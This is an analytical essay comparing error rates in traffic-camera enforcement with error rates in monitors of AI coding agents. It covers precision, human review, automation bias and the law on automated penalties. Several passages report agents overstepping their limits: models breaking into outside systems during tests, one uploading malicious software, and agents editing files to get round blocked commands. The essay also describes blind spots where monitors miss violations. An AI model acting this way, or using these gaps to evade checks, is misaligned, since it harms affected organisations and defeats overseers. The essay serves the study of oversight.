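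In its *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), the mayor's office called the audit inconclusive and pointed out that it had taken the cameras offline, voided erroneous tickets and paid refunds. The 10% may well be imprecise, but URS would have had to overstate the errors fortyfold for the city's original claim to be right. A count of withdrawn tickets could easily have produced a figure as low as the city's. If 10% of tickets were wrong and one in 40 wrongly fined drivers got the ticket cancelled, the city would have withdrawn a quarter of one percent of all tickets.

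Baltimore later restarted its cameras, and the Baltimore City Comptroller audited the new programme for July 2017 to April 2018. *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*, an article on a site hostile to camera enforcement, derives an error rate of at least 2.9% from the audit. The article's text describes these "tickets" as erroneous violations that the equipment generated. If reviewers discarded some of them before mailing, the city sent out fewer than 24,237 wrong tickets.

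### Legal parking and New York's bus cameras

AI cameras on the windshields of MTA buses mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes on the M79 and Bx35 routes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of them were legally parked. The M79's bus lane has gaps where drivers may park, and the cameras had not been programmed to recognise them. One resident, George Han, received three tickets in one day and more than ten in all.

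Most of the other mistaken tickets went out during what should have been a 60-day warning period, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). Many of those drivers may have been blocking the lane, but the city wasn't supposed to fine anyone for it yet. All 3,800 tickets were issued in error, but only the 870 or so for legal parking were clearly false positives.

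The MTA had issued more than 530,000 bus-lane tickets since 2019. The mistaken ones come to 0.7% of that total, and those for legal parking to 0.16%. As with the English cameras, the errors were concentrated, all of them on the M79 and Bx35 bus routes. Someone who parked legally on East 79th Street every day therefore ran a much higher risk than 0.16%.

Hayden AI, the company that supplied the cameras, told The Public's Radio that the problems had "nothing to do with the AI" and came from configuration. The company may be right, since the software could have identified every car and its position correctly. If so, a test of image recognition alone would have missed the fault. The warning period was supposed to reveal such mistakes before anyone had to pay, but the system wrongly issued fines during that period too.

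### Rejected events in New York's speed programme

Verra rejected 36.6% of events from New York's speed cameras in 2022. Many of these involved drivers who were speeding but whom the city could not identify, so the rejection rate is not the cameras' error rate. The rejection rate rose to 41.5% in the first half of 2023, when Verra rejected 748,468 events because the plate was missing or temporary.

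The New York City Comptroller's auditors sampled 195 rejections by Verra, the city's contractor, and found problems with 23, or about 12%. Verra had misapplied the city's criteria in 12 cases and lacked the records to justify the other 11. These rejections may have let off guilty drivers, so the 12% isn't comparable to Baltimore's 10%, which measures how often innocent drivers were fined. The auditors concluded that New York issued its notices accurately, but they published no error rate for them.

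The city could have used some rejections to judge how well its equipment worked. One Brooklyn camera recorded 1,031 events in December 2022, and Verra rejected 950 of them. A Queens camera recorded 702 events, which led to just 13 notices. Verra labeled most of the rejections from both cameras "No Vehicle Present", a criterion it admitted to applying incorrectly. In the auditors' sample, four of the ten events with that label did show a vehicle.

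A radar unit that recorded nonexistent cars would produce rejections under the same label. The city received only totals for each category, without images or a breakdown by location, so it could not tell whether rejections came from a faulty radar or a careless contractor. It told the auditors that its next contract would require access to rejected events.

### Rare violations and low precision

Automatic plate readers check the plates of passing cars against a list of wanted vehicles and alert the police to a match. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 71% came from misread plates, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong*, which draws on records obtained by Business Insider. In one case, the software repeatedly mistook an innocent driver's car for a stolen one because it read a 9 as an 8.

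At most 29% of the alerts were correct. Flock Safety, the manufacturer, replied that Roseville used older hardware and had asked for its cameras to face the rear of cars from higher up and farther away than usual. Roseville said none of the wrong alerts led to a stop or an arrest, because its officers must verify the plate themselves before acting.

Precision can be low even when the cameras misread very few plates. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are on the list, and the cameras recognise all 100. If the software mistakes one in 4,000 of the other cars for a listed one, it produces 250 false alerts, and 71% of its alerts are wrong. Baltimore's false positive rate could have been similarly small. If 200 million law-abiding cars passed its cameras in 2012, 70,000 wrong tickets would amount to 0.035% of them.

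Precision depends on three quantities. Prevalence, π, is the share of all acts that are violations. The detection rate, d, is the share of violations that the machine catches, or one minus the false negative rate. The false positive rate is f. Out of all acts, the machine correctly flags a share πd and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f, so:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose AI agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are violations, and a monitor catches 90% of the violations and flags 0.5% of the other actions. It correctly flags 90 actions and wrongly flags about 500 of the remaining 99,900. Its precision is 90/590, or about 15%, so if each flag led to an automatic suspension, about 85% of the suspensions would be wrong. For even half its flags to be right, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

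The same monitor would have a precision of over 99% in a test where half the actions were violations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks set prevalence far above any rate found in deployment, so their precision figures are a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use. The paper also describes a limit on how far raising the threshold for a flag can reduce false accusations. If 1% of innocent runs receive the highest possible suspicion score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

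### Adding another check

Suppose a second, independent check reviews everything the monitor flags and clears 95% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones. About 25 false flags and 85.5 true ones remain, so precision rises from 15% to about 77%. The share of violations caught falls only slightly, from 90% to 85.5%.

This result depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Suppose instead that they share a blind spot, such as the same outdated list of permissions, and that it causes some of the false flags. The second check will confirm every one of those. If it still clears 95% of the other false flags, precision changes as follows:

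| Share of false flags caused by the common blind spot | False flags that remain | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 77% |
| 10% | 72 | 54% |
| 50% | 262 | 25% |
| All | 500 | 15% |

If the second check repeats all of the monitor's false accusations, it is slightly worse than useless, because it removes some true flags and no false ones. A designer therefore needs to test the second check on actions that the monitor has already flagged. Even a 95% success rate on ordinary innocent actions would not show how often the two make the same mistakes.

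New York's human reviewers approved hundreds of bus-lane tickets for legally parked cars, and the transportation department declined to explain why. A reviewer who checked only that a car was at the kerb on a bus route, and not whether the bus lane was interrupted there, would have repeated the camera's mistake.

Shared blind spots can also hide violations. Anthropic ran its monitors on records of three of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that the company believed had no internet connection. The monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the case Anthropic found most worrying, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. The classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode, which are not given the agent's reasoning, would have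 blocked two of the three incidents. Checks that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistake.

People can review only so many flags, which is another reason to add a check. ai.rud.is (2026), a personal site that discusses Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes an internal monitoring system whose second stage filters out false positives, leaving about 50 runs a week for researchers to read.

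### Published error rates for agent monitors

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 actions that Claude Code had taken for the company's own employees. The quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower pass reduced that to 0.4% by clearing about 95% of the false flags, the same share as in the invented example. The slower pass also cleared some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the filter to 17% after both passes.

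The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. With so few cases, the 17% miss rate represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them.

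In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without authorising it to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic did not publish how common dangerous actions are, so its figures don't show what share of the classifier's blocks are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, about 68% of blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were dangerous, 17% if one in 1,000 were, and only 2% if one in 10,000 were. Employees of an AI company may also give their agents different work, and clearer instructions, than other customers do.

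Anthropic later reported that the miss rate on Apollo Research's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after engineers strengthened the classifier. It gave no new false positive rate with that result or with the experiment on paid testers. A classifier that blocks more attacks may also block more innocent actions, so the earlier false positive rate of 0.4% may no longer hold.

Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026, the Codex monitor approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. If all of those requests were harmless, the monitor's false positive rate was 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless.

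The OpenAI team measured misses on artificial cases because dangerous actions were too rare in its own traffic. The monitor missed 9.7% of cases in which an overeager agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible. It missed 0.7% of attacks that used hidden instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. The miss rate for attacks rose to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although the team often agreed with the monitor that the cases it allowed were not serious. The tests of the monitor's refusals also leave out harm that an agent does inside the sandbox.

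OpenAI has a separate system that monitors its internal coding agents after they act. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over tens of millions of runs, many of them during deliberate tests. It also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but like Anthropic's 52 cases, this comparison covers only incidents that a person had noticed. The number of alerts also can't establish precision without a published count of how many were correct.

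### When the user has not stated the limits

Independent tests have produced much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. An answer key for each task listed what the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the authorised changes and allowed 81% of the unauthorised ones.

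Auto mode missed 115 violations, partly because it exempts edits inside the project folder from review. Agents that couldn't find the usual command often edited a file to get the same result, and 51 of the missed violations happened this way. Among the 160 changes the classifier did examine, it still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Across all 253 changes, auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised ones and 19.8% of the authorised ones, so a block was no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. Ji and colleagues caution that their results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Another AI model judged each change, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

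*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The monitors missed between 54% and 93% of violations, and none blocked violations significantly more often than authorised actions.

In 132 of 143 cases, the rule that made the agent's action a violation appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's counted as a violation. This is like testing a speed camera against an unposted speed limit.

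When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, both kinds of error fell sharply:

| Monitor | Violations missed, original request | Violations missed, rules stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
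| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from those in the live runs because the monitors sometimes decide the same case differently. The agents also behaved better with the rules stated, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks.

Using a more capable monitor did not make up for leaving the rules unstated. A stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and a refusal counts as a block. Wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

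Yang and colleagues wrote the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which an ordinary user's instructions may not be. Some errors remained even with these rules. Codex's monitor approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged that they could do little harm. Its decisions are therefore a poor record of whether the agent broke a rule, though low potential harm may be a reasonable basis for letting an action proceed.

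### From single actions to whole runs

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, so a small error rate per action can become a large one per run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites the fact that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false positives alone could produce that figure. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions will contain a block.

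In practice, errors are not independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested an experimental detector for agents that leak information, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of innocent actions. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of runs would have had at least one. Only 59% did, because the flags clustered in the same runs. Only 24% of the flagged actions were leaks. Halting a run at any flag would stop more than half of all runs, so the paper sets a separate, stricter threshold for whole runs.

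Clustering also makes repeated flags weaker evidence than they seem. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions at random, the chance that it blocks three given actions in a row by an innocent agent is about one in 16 million. But if the monitor misclassifies a command and the agent retries it, another block is likely. If each retry has a 50% chance of being blocked, the chance of three blocks in a row rises to one in 1,000.

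George Han received more than ten tickets because he kept parking legally in a place where the cameras repeated the same mistake. A rule that increased the penalty for repeat offenders would have punished him more heavily with each mistaken ticket.

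## What a human check before the penalty adds

City employees approved George Han's tickets before they went out, so a human check does not always catch a machine's mistake. How much the check adds varies widely between programmes. In Queensland, reviewers threw out about 96% of the cases the software flagged. In New Orleans, police officers decided most citations in less time than it takes to watch the video.

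### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Queensland uses AI to look for phone and seatbelt offences in photos from nine portable cameras and twelve fixed lanes. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), a reviewer at the contractor that runs the system checks every photo the software flags. Automatic cropping first hides details unrelated to the offence. Two officials at the Queensland Revenue Office then examine each remaining case, much as two people do in Western Australia.

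| Stage in 2024 | Cases received | Cases passed on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Contractor's reviewers | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 94.9% |
| Revenue Office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 16.8% |

The figures in the millions are counts of assessments, not cars, because the software can assess the same photo for both offences. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew.

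Queensland's auditor explains that the software sends so many cases to the contractor so that people can check more of its assessments while its accuracy improves. If every flag had become a fine, the state would have issued up to 2.7 million fines of more than A$1,000 each, nearly 24 times the actual number and about one for every two residents. But without reviewers, the transport department would presumably have set the software to flag far fewer cases, and more offenders would have escaped.

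Revenue Office officials rejected 23,000 of the cases that the contractor's reviewers had approved, or one in six. If the state had relied on the contractor alone, it would have issued 20% more fines. The published figures do not include reasons for the rejections, so some of the 23,000 may have been real offences with poor photos.

These checks take little labour. If a contractor's reviewer spends ten seconds on each case and each official spends a minute, the contractor needs 7,500 hours a year and the Revenue Office about 4,600, or seven or eight full-time jobs in total.

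The auditor credited the programme with useful controls, including weekly audits that compare the AI's results with human assessments. It mainly criticised the transport department for not doing the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required for the past year. Without that assessment, the department could not know whether it had found all the risks. The department also had no central list of the AI systems it used.

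One such risk came up at a hearing on the audit, recorded in the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). The committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who had a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt and kept a doctor's letter in the glove box. Police officers had accepted these letters for decades, but after the cameras arrived the constituents were fined because the state apparently now wanted a different form. Unlike an officer at the roadside, three reviewers looking at the same photo could not read the letter.

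### Three-second reviews in New Orleans

New Orleans also has two layers of human review. The contractor's staff check each event, then a police officer working overtime approves or rejects the citation. The officer is supposed to confirm the violation, lane, plate and registration from photos and a 12-second video.

The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2020) compared the officers' pace with the police department's own policy, which allowed no more than 70 citations an hour. Officers had reviewed 94% of citations faster than that. A follow-up report, *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2026), found that very quick reviews had become more common:

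| Time spent on a citation | 2016 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 seconds | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| 10 seconds or less | 47% | 58% | 68% |
| 3 seconds or less | 1% | 5% | 23% |

Officers spent three seconds or less on about 70,000 of the more than 300,000 citations the city issued for 2024. The data showed only when an officer decided each citation, so investigators measured the time since that officer's previous decision. An officer with several browser windows open could produce some short gaps without rushing, but the inspector general's office doubted that this explained so many.

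The police department now requires officers to review 60 to 80 citations an hour. An officer who spends ten seconds on each can finish 80 in under 14 minutes, so meeting the hourly target doesn't show that the officer reviewed them carefully.

The department's checks also favoured approval. At the time of the first report, a second police unit rechecked every citation that an officer rejected, but nobody rechecked the approvals. By 2024 a supervisor was checking a sample of approvals, about 100 that year. Even if 1% of citations had been wrong, a random sample of 100 would have had a 37% chance of containing no errors.

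Nobody knows how many innocent owners the hasty reviews harmed. The city dismissed about 300 citations for reasons such as a misread plate or no violation. That is only 0.1% of the total, but the figure excludes errors that went unnoticed. The contractor had already screened the events, so most citations were probably correct however little time the officers spent reviewing them.

Slower reviews would still have missed some errors. New Orleans sometimes fined drivers for speeding in school zones on days when the school was closed, because the cameras followed the school board's calendar and many schools had their own. In 2016 the city also issued about 42,000 citations, 17% of the total, after the legal deadline. Officers could look up the date that determined the deadline, but their review did not include checking it.

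### Automation bias

The New Orleans officers may have been bored or in a hurry, but people also defer to machines when they are trying hard. Psychologists call this automation bias. A person accepts a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence for themselves, or misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how suggestions attributed to an AI system affect doctors' judgments. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,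 the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience helped, but even the experts misread most of the images when the suggestion was wrong. A number plate is easier to read than a mammogram, so the effect on camera reviewers may be smaller. An agency could reduce it by having reviewers record what they see before they learn the machine's conclusion. For example, a reviewer who has to type the plate number from the photo first cannot simply agree with the software's reading.

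An agency can also test its reviewers by planting cases with known errors. If New Orleans had put 50 citations with the wrong plate into each officer's queue, it would soon have learned whether a ten-second review could catch them. The same test would work for people who review sanctions on agents, using recorded runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

### What the law requires

The New Orleans inspector general's office treated the speed of the officers' reviews as both a legal and a practical risk. Its first report cited *McMahon v. City of New Orleans*, a 2013 appeal decision, for the principle that due process requires sufficient review of computer-generated citations. Legislators elsewhere have written rules about human review, but few of those rules specify how careful the review must be.

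Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive with a similar rule. Article 22 does not require a person to check every penalty or set a minimum time for a check. But under European regulators' guidance, a token gesture does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

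A Dutch appeal court considered this question in 2023, in a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after the company's software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Automatically suspending a person who runs an AI agent could raise the same issue if losing the account affected them seriously enough. Article 22 protects only people, so a company that runs agents cannot rely on it.

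The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with a more permissive rule. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. In most cases, human review can therefore come after the penalty. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, so a reflexive click to approve it probably would not qualify.

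China has a stricter rule about timing. Under its Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, an agency cannot use records from electronic monitoring equipment as evidence for a penalty until it has reviewed them. The equipment must also meet technical standards, and the agency must mark it clearly and publish its location. The law does not specify that a human must do the review or how long it should take, so a three-second glance might be enough.

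Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. It does not require a person to approve each output, except in some uses of biometric identification. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk by their use, including some in law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A monitor for coding agents would probably not count as high-risk.

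### How carefully people review agents' actions

Most of the evidence about agents comes from people who approve actions before they run, not from people who confirm sanctions. The harm from a careless approval differs, since it can delete a database in the first job and, in New Orleans, fines an innocent vehicle owner in the second. But in both jobs, nearly every case deserves the same answer, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

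Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users would also approve most prompts, since most commands are harmless. Users do object to larger proposals, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents. An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives clearer evidence of fatigue. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

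The testers would also have added little to the monitor. They blocked only six commands that it had allowed. Together, the testers and the monitor would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users give the agent more freedom than new ones do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that they also interrupt it more often. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work. Watching is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, but it doesn't help an operator who needs someone to check an accusation.

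*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Long-term data on code review show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the change, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. But reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which suggests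 they were looking less closely.

Better information can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe, often because of something the agent had done earlier. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor, a request that seems harmless without the history. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

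| What the prompt showed | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55% | 8% |
| The exact action | 23.4 seconds | 43% | 10% |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 33% | 13% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24% | 14% |

The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, but both differ greatly from the short description. Reviewers who saw the history took about twice as long and approved far fewer unsafe requests. They also refused slightly more of the safe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert, so reviewers who see one unsafe request in a thousand may do worse.

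People can do at least as well as software at reviewing an agent's actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's results imply that people who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the seven, compared with 54% for an automated reviewer. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, because they mostly chose "ask me" as their rule and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. People may have done better here than in Anthropic's experiment because 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone.

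An approval is also poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A monitor that learned its rules from past approvals would therefore learn partly from careless ones.

### Staffing a 1% review

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each takes 1,000 actions a day. Reviewing 1% of the 10 million actions means 100,000 reviews a day. The number of reviewers needed on duty is:

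reviewers = reviews per day × seconds per review / seconds each reviewer works per day

A person who spends six hours a day on reviews works 21,600 seconds, which gives these results:

| Time per review | Basis | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The fastest quarter or so of New Orleans reviews | 14 |
| 16.3 seconds | Short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment | 76 |
| 33.2 seconds | Best prompt in the same experiment | 154 |
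| 60 seconds | The pace New Orleans police policy now expects | 278 |

If each agent acted every five seconds around the clock, it would take 17,280 actions a day, and the fleet would need nearly 2,700 reviewers instead of 154.

The reviewers would find few violations if the company chose the 1% at random. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, the fleet commits 1,000 violations a day and the sample contains about ten. At the error rate Hossain and colleagues measured for the best prompt, the 154 reviewers would recognise seven or eight of them.

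### Three ways to use reviewers

A monitor can choose cases much better than chance. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.4% of innocent actions. It then produces about 40,900 flags a day, of which 900 are correct. Before a sanction follows, the company could have people check every flag, a random sample of flags, or only severe sanctions such as suspensions. For the last option, suppose the monitor proposes 50 suspensions a day.

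| Design | Reviews per day | Time per review | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything flagged | 40,900 | 33.2 seconds | 63 |
| Random sample of flags | 300 | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Severe sanctions only | 50 | 30 minutes | 5 |

Reviewing every case gives each operator some protection, and it works well in Queensland. But Queensland's contractor checks about 7,400 cases a day, and this fleet would produce more than five times as many. Inattentive officers in New Orleans approved citations, nearly all of which were probably correct. Because about 98% of this fleet's flags are wrong, inattentive reviewers would instead get into the habit of dismissing them, including the real violations.

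A random sample can show how often sanctions are wrong. If a reviewer finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen sanctions, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its sanctions are wrong. But the sample doesn't help an operator whose case is not in it. If the monitor in this example sanctioned every action it flagged, the sample would reveal the problem on the first day, after about 40,000 wrongful sanctions. A sample this small could also miss a rare fault like England's.

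Reviewing only severe sanctions gives people time to read the whole run and find out which rule applied. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar way to sort actions, based on how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Software always refuses some dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with its monitor running.

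By that logic, the machine can block actions without review, since a wrong block usually means only a retry, but a person should decide on suspensions. For a fleet of this size, this division makes the best use of reviewers' time, especially if two more people sample the milder penalties. Reviewers must examine the blocks behind a proposed suspension, not just count them, because several may come from one misread command.

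A shared fault could still overwhelm the reviewers. If a bad update led the monitor to propose suspending all 10,000 agents in one morning, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about five and a half months for five people working every day. The company should decide in advance whether an unreviewed suspension lapses or takes effect. Letting it lapse is usually safer, because the monitor can keep blocking the dangerous actions.

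## Who receives the penalty

A reviewer who confirms that a car was speeding still doesn't know who was driving it. The number plate identifies only the registered owner, who may have lent the car to someone else. Some legal systems penalise the owner regardless. Others try to identify the driver by requiring the owner to name them or by photographing the driver's face.

### Charging the owner

Chicago charged owners $90 when a camera caught their cars running a red light. Owners could escape the fine by showing that the car or its plates had been stolen, or that they had sold the car, but not by showing that someone else was driving. Several owners who said they had not been driving sued the city and lost. In *Idris v. City of Chicago*, Judge Easterbrook (2009) wrote for a federal appeals court that fining the owner was rational because a camera identifies cars more reliably than drivers.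 If owners could blame a friend or a child, the city would find it almost impossible to prove them wrong.

Easterbrook added that owners would lend their cars more carefully and could often recover the money from the driver. The plaintiffs gave the example of a parent in California whose child drives the family car at college in Chicago. Easterbrook conceded that the parent might have no control over the car, but held that lawmakers may prefer a simple rule to a precise one. He applied a lenient test because a $90 fine does not affect a fundamental right. The decision therefore establishes that the rule is constitutional, but not that it is fair to the parent.

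Dutch law also makes the owner pay. Joost Falk was fined 240 guilders, about €109, because someone driving his car failed to give way to a pedestrian. He told the prosecutor who the driver was and still had to pay. By then he was bankrupt and had fallen out with the driver, so he had little hope of getting the money back.

In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights rejected, by a majority, a car owner's complaint about being fined for a driver's offence. It agreed with the Dutch Supreme Court that the law makes owners pay on the driver's behalf without blaming them for the offence. The fine is limited and leaves no criminal record. An owner can avoid the fine if someone used the car against his will and he could not have prevented it, if he had already sold the car, or if he had hired it out commercially for up to three months. He can also argue that the police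 had a realistic chance to stop the driver.

St. Louis presumed that the owner was the driver unless the owner proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Missouri struck down the city's ordinance in *Sarah Tupper, et al. v. City of St. Louis, et al* (2015) because the city had to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the presumption made owners disprove one of them. St. Louis was more lenient than Chicago in that an owner could escape the fine by proving she had not been driving. But St. Louis accused her of running a red light, while Chicago only held her responsible for what her car had done.

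Florida has a similar dispute over its red-light camera law, which sets a $158 penalty and makes the images a rebuttable presumption against the owner (Florida Senate). In March 2026 a Broward County judge threw out a ticket because the law makes owners prove that they were not driving. WFTV reports that the judge considered such cases "quasi-criminal", so the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt who was driving. A lawyer interviewed for News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026) said the decision would affect other counties only if a higher court upheld it or issued a statewide ruling. Challenges to Florida's school-bus and school-zone cameras have met dismissals and delays (LaGrone, 2026, *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks*).

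### Making the owner name the driver

In Britain, the police can require a car's registered keeper to say who was driving, and refusing is a separate offence. Gerard O'Halloran admitted driving at 69 miles per hour where the temporary limit was 40, and received a £100 fine and six penalty points. Idris Francis, whose car was doing 47 in a 30 zone, claimed a right to silence. A court fined him £750 and gave him three points for refusing to answer.

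In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), both men argued that the law forced them to incriminate themselves, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled 15 to 2 that their trials had been fair. The majority reasoned that people who keep cars accept some regulation because cars can cause grave injury. The police could ask only who was driving, and prosecutors still had to prove the speeding. A keeper who did not know who was driving, and could not have found out with reasonable diligence, committed no offence.

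Judge Pavlovschi, dissenting in *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom*, rejected the idea that people who keep a car accept a duty to tell the police who was driving it. His objection has some force for people who can't get to work without a car.

Three years later the same court limited what a state may infer from ownership. A radar recorded an Austrian's car at 181 kilometres per hour in a 130 zone. He ignored a demand to name the driver, so the authorities fined him for speeding as if he had been driving. The court found that this breached his right to a fair hearing and the presumption of innocence, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *'Deeming' Traffic Offences Breaches Right to Presumption of Innocence and Silence*. A state may punish an owner for refusing to answer, but that does not entitle it to assume he was the one speeding.

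### Photographing the driver

Germany generally punishes the driver, so its speed cameras photograph faces. In 2009 a court in Potsdam fined a motorist €135 for driving 37 kilometres per hour over the limit. He argued that the photograph violated his privacy and that no official had decided to suspect him before the camera took it.

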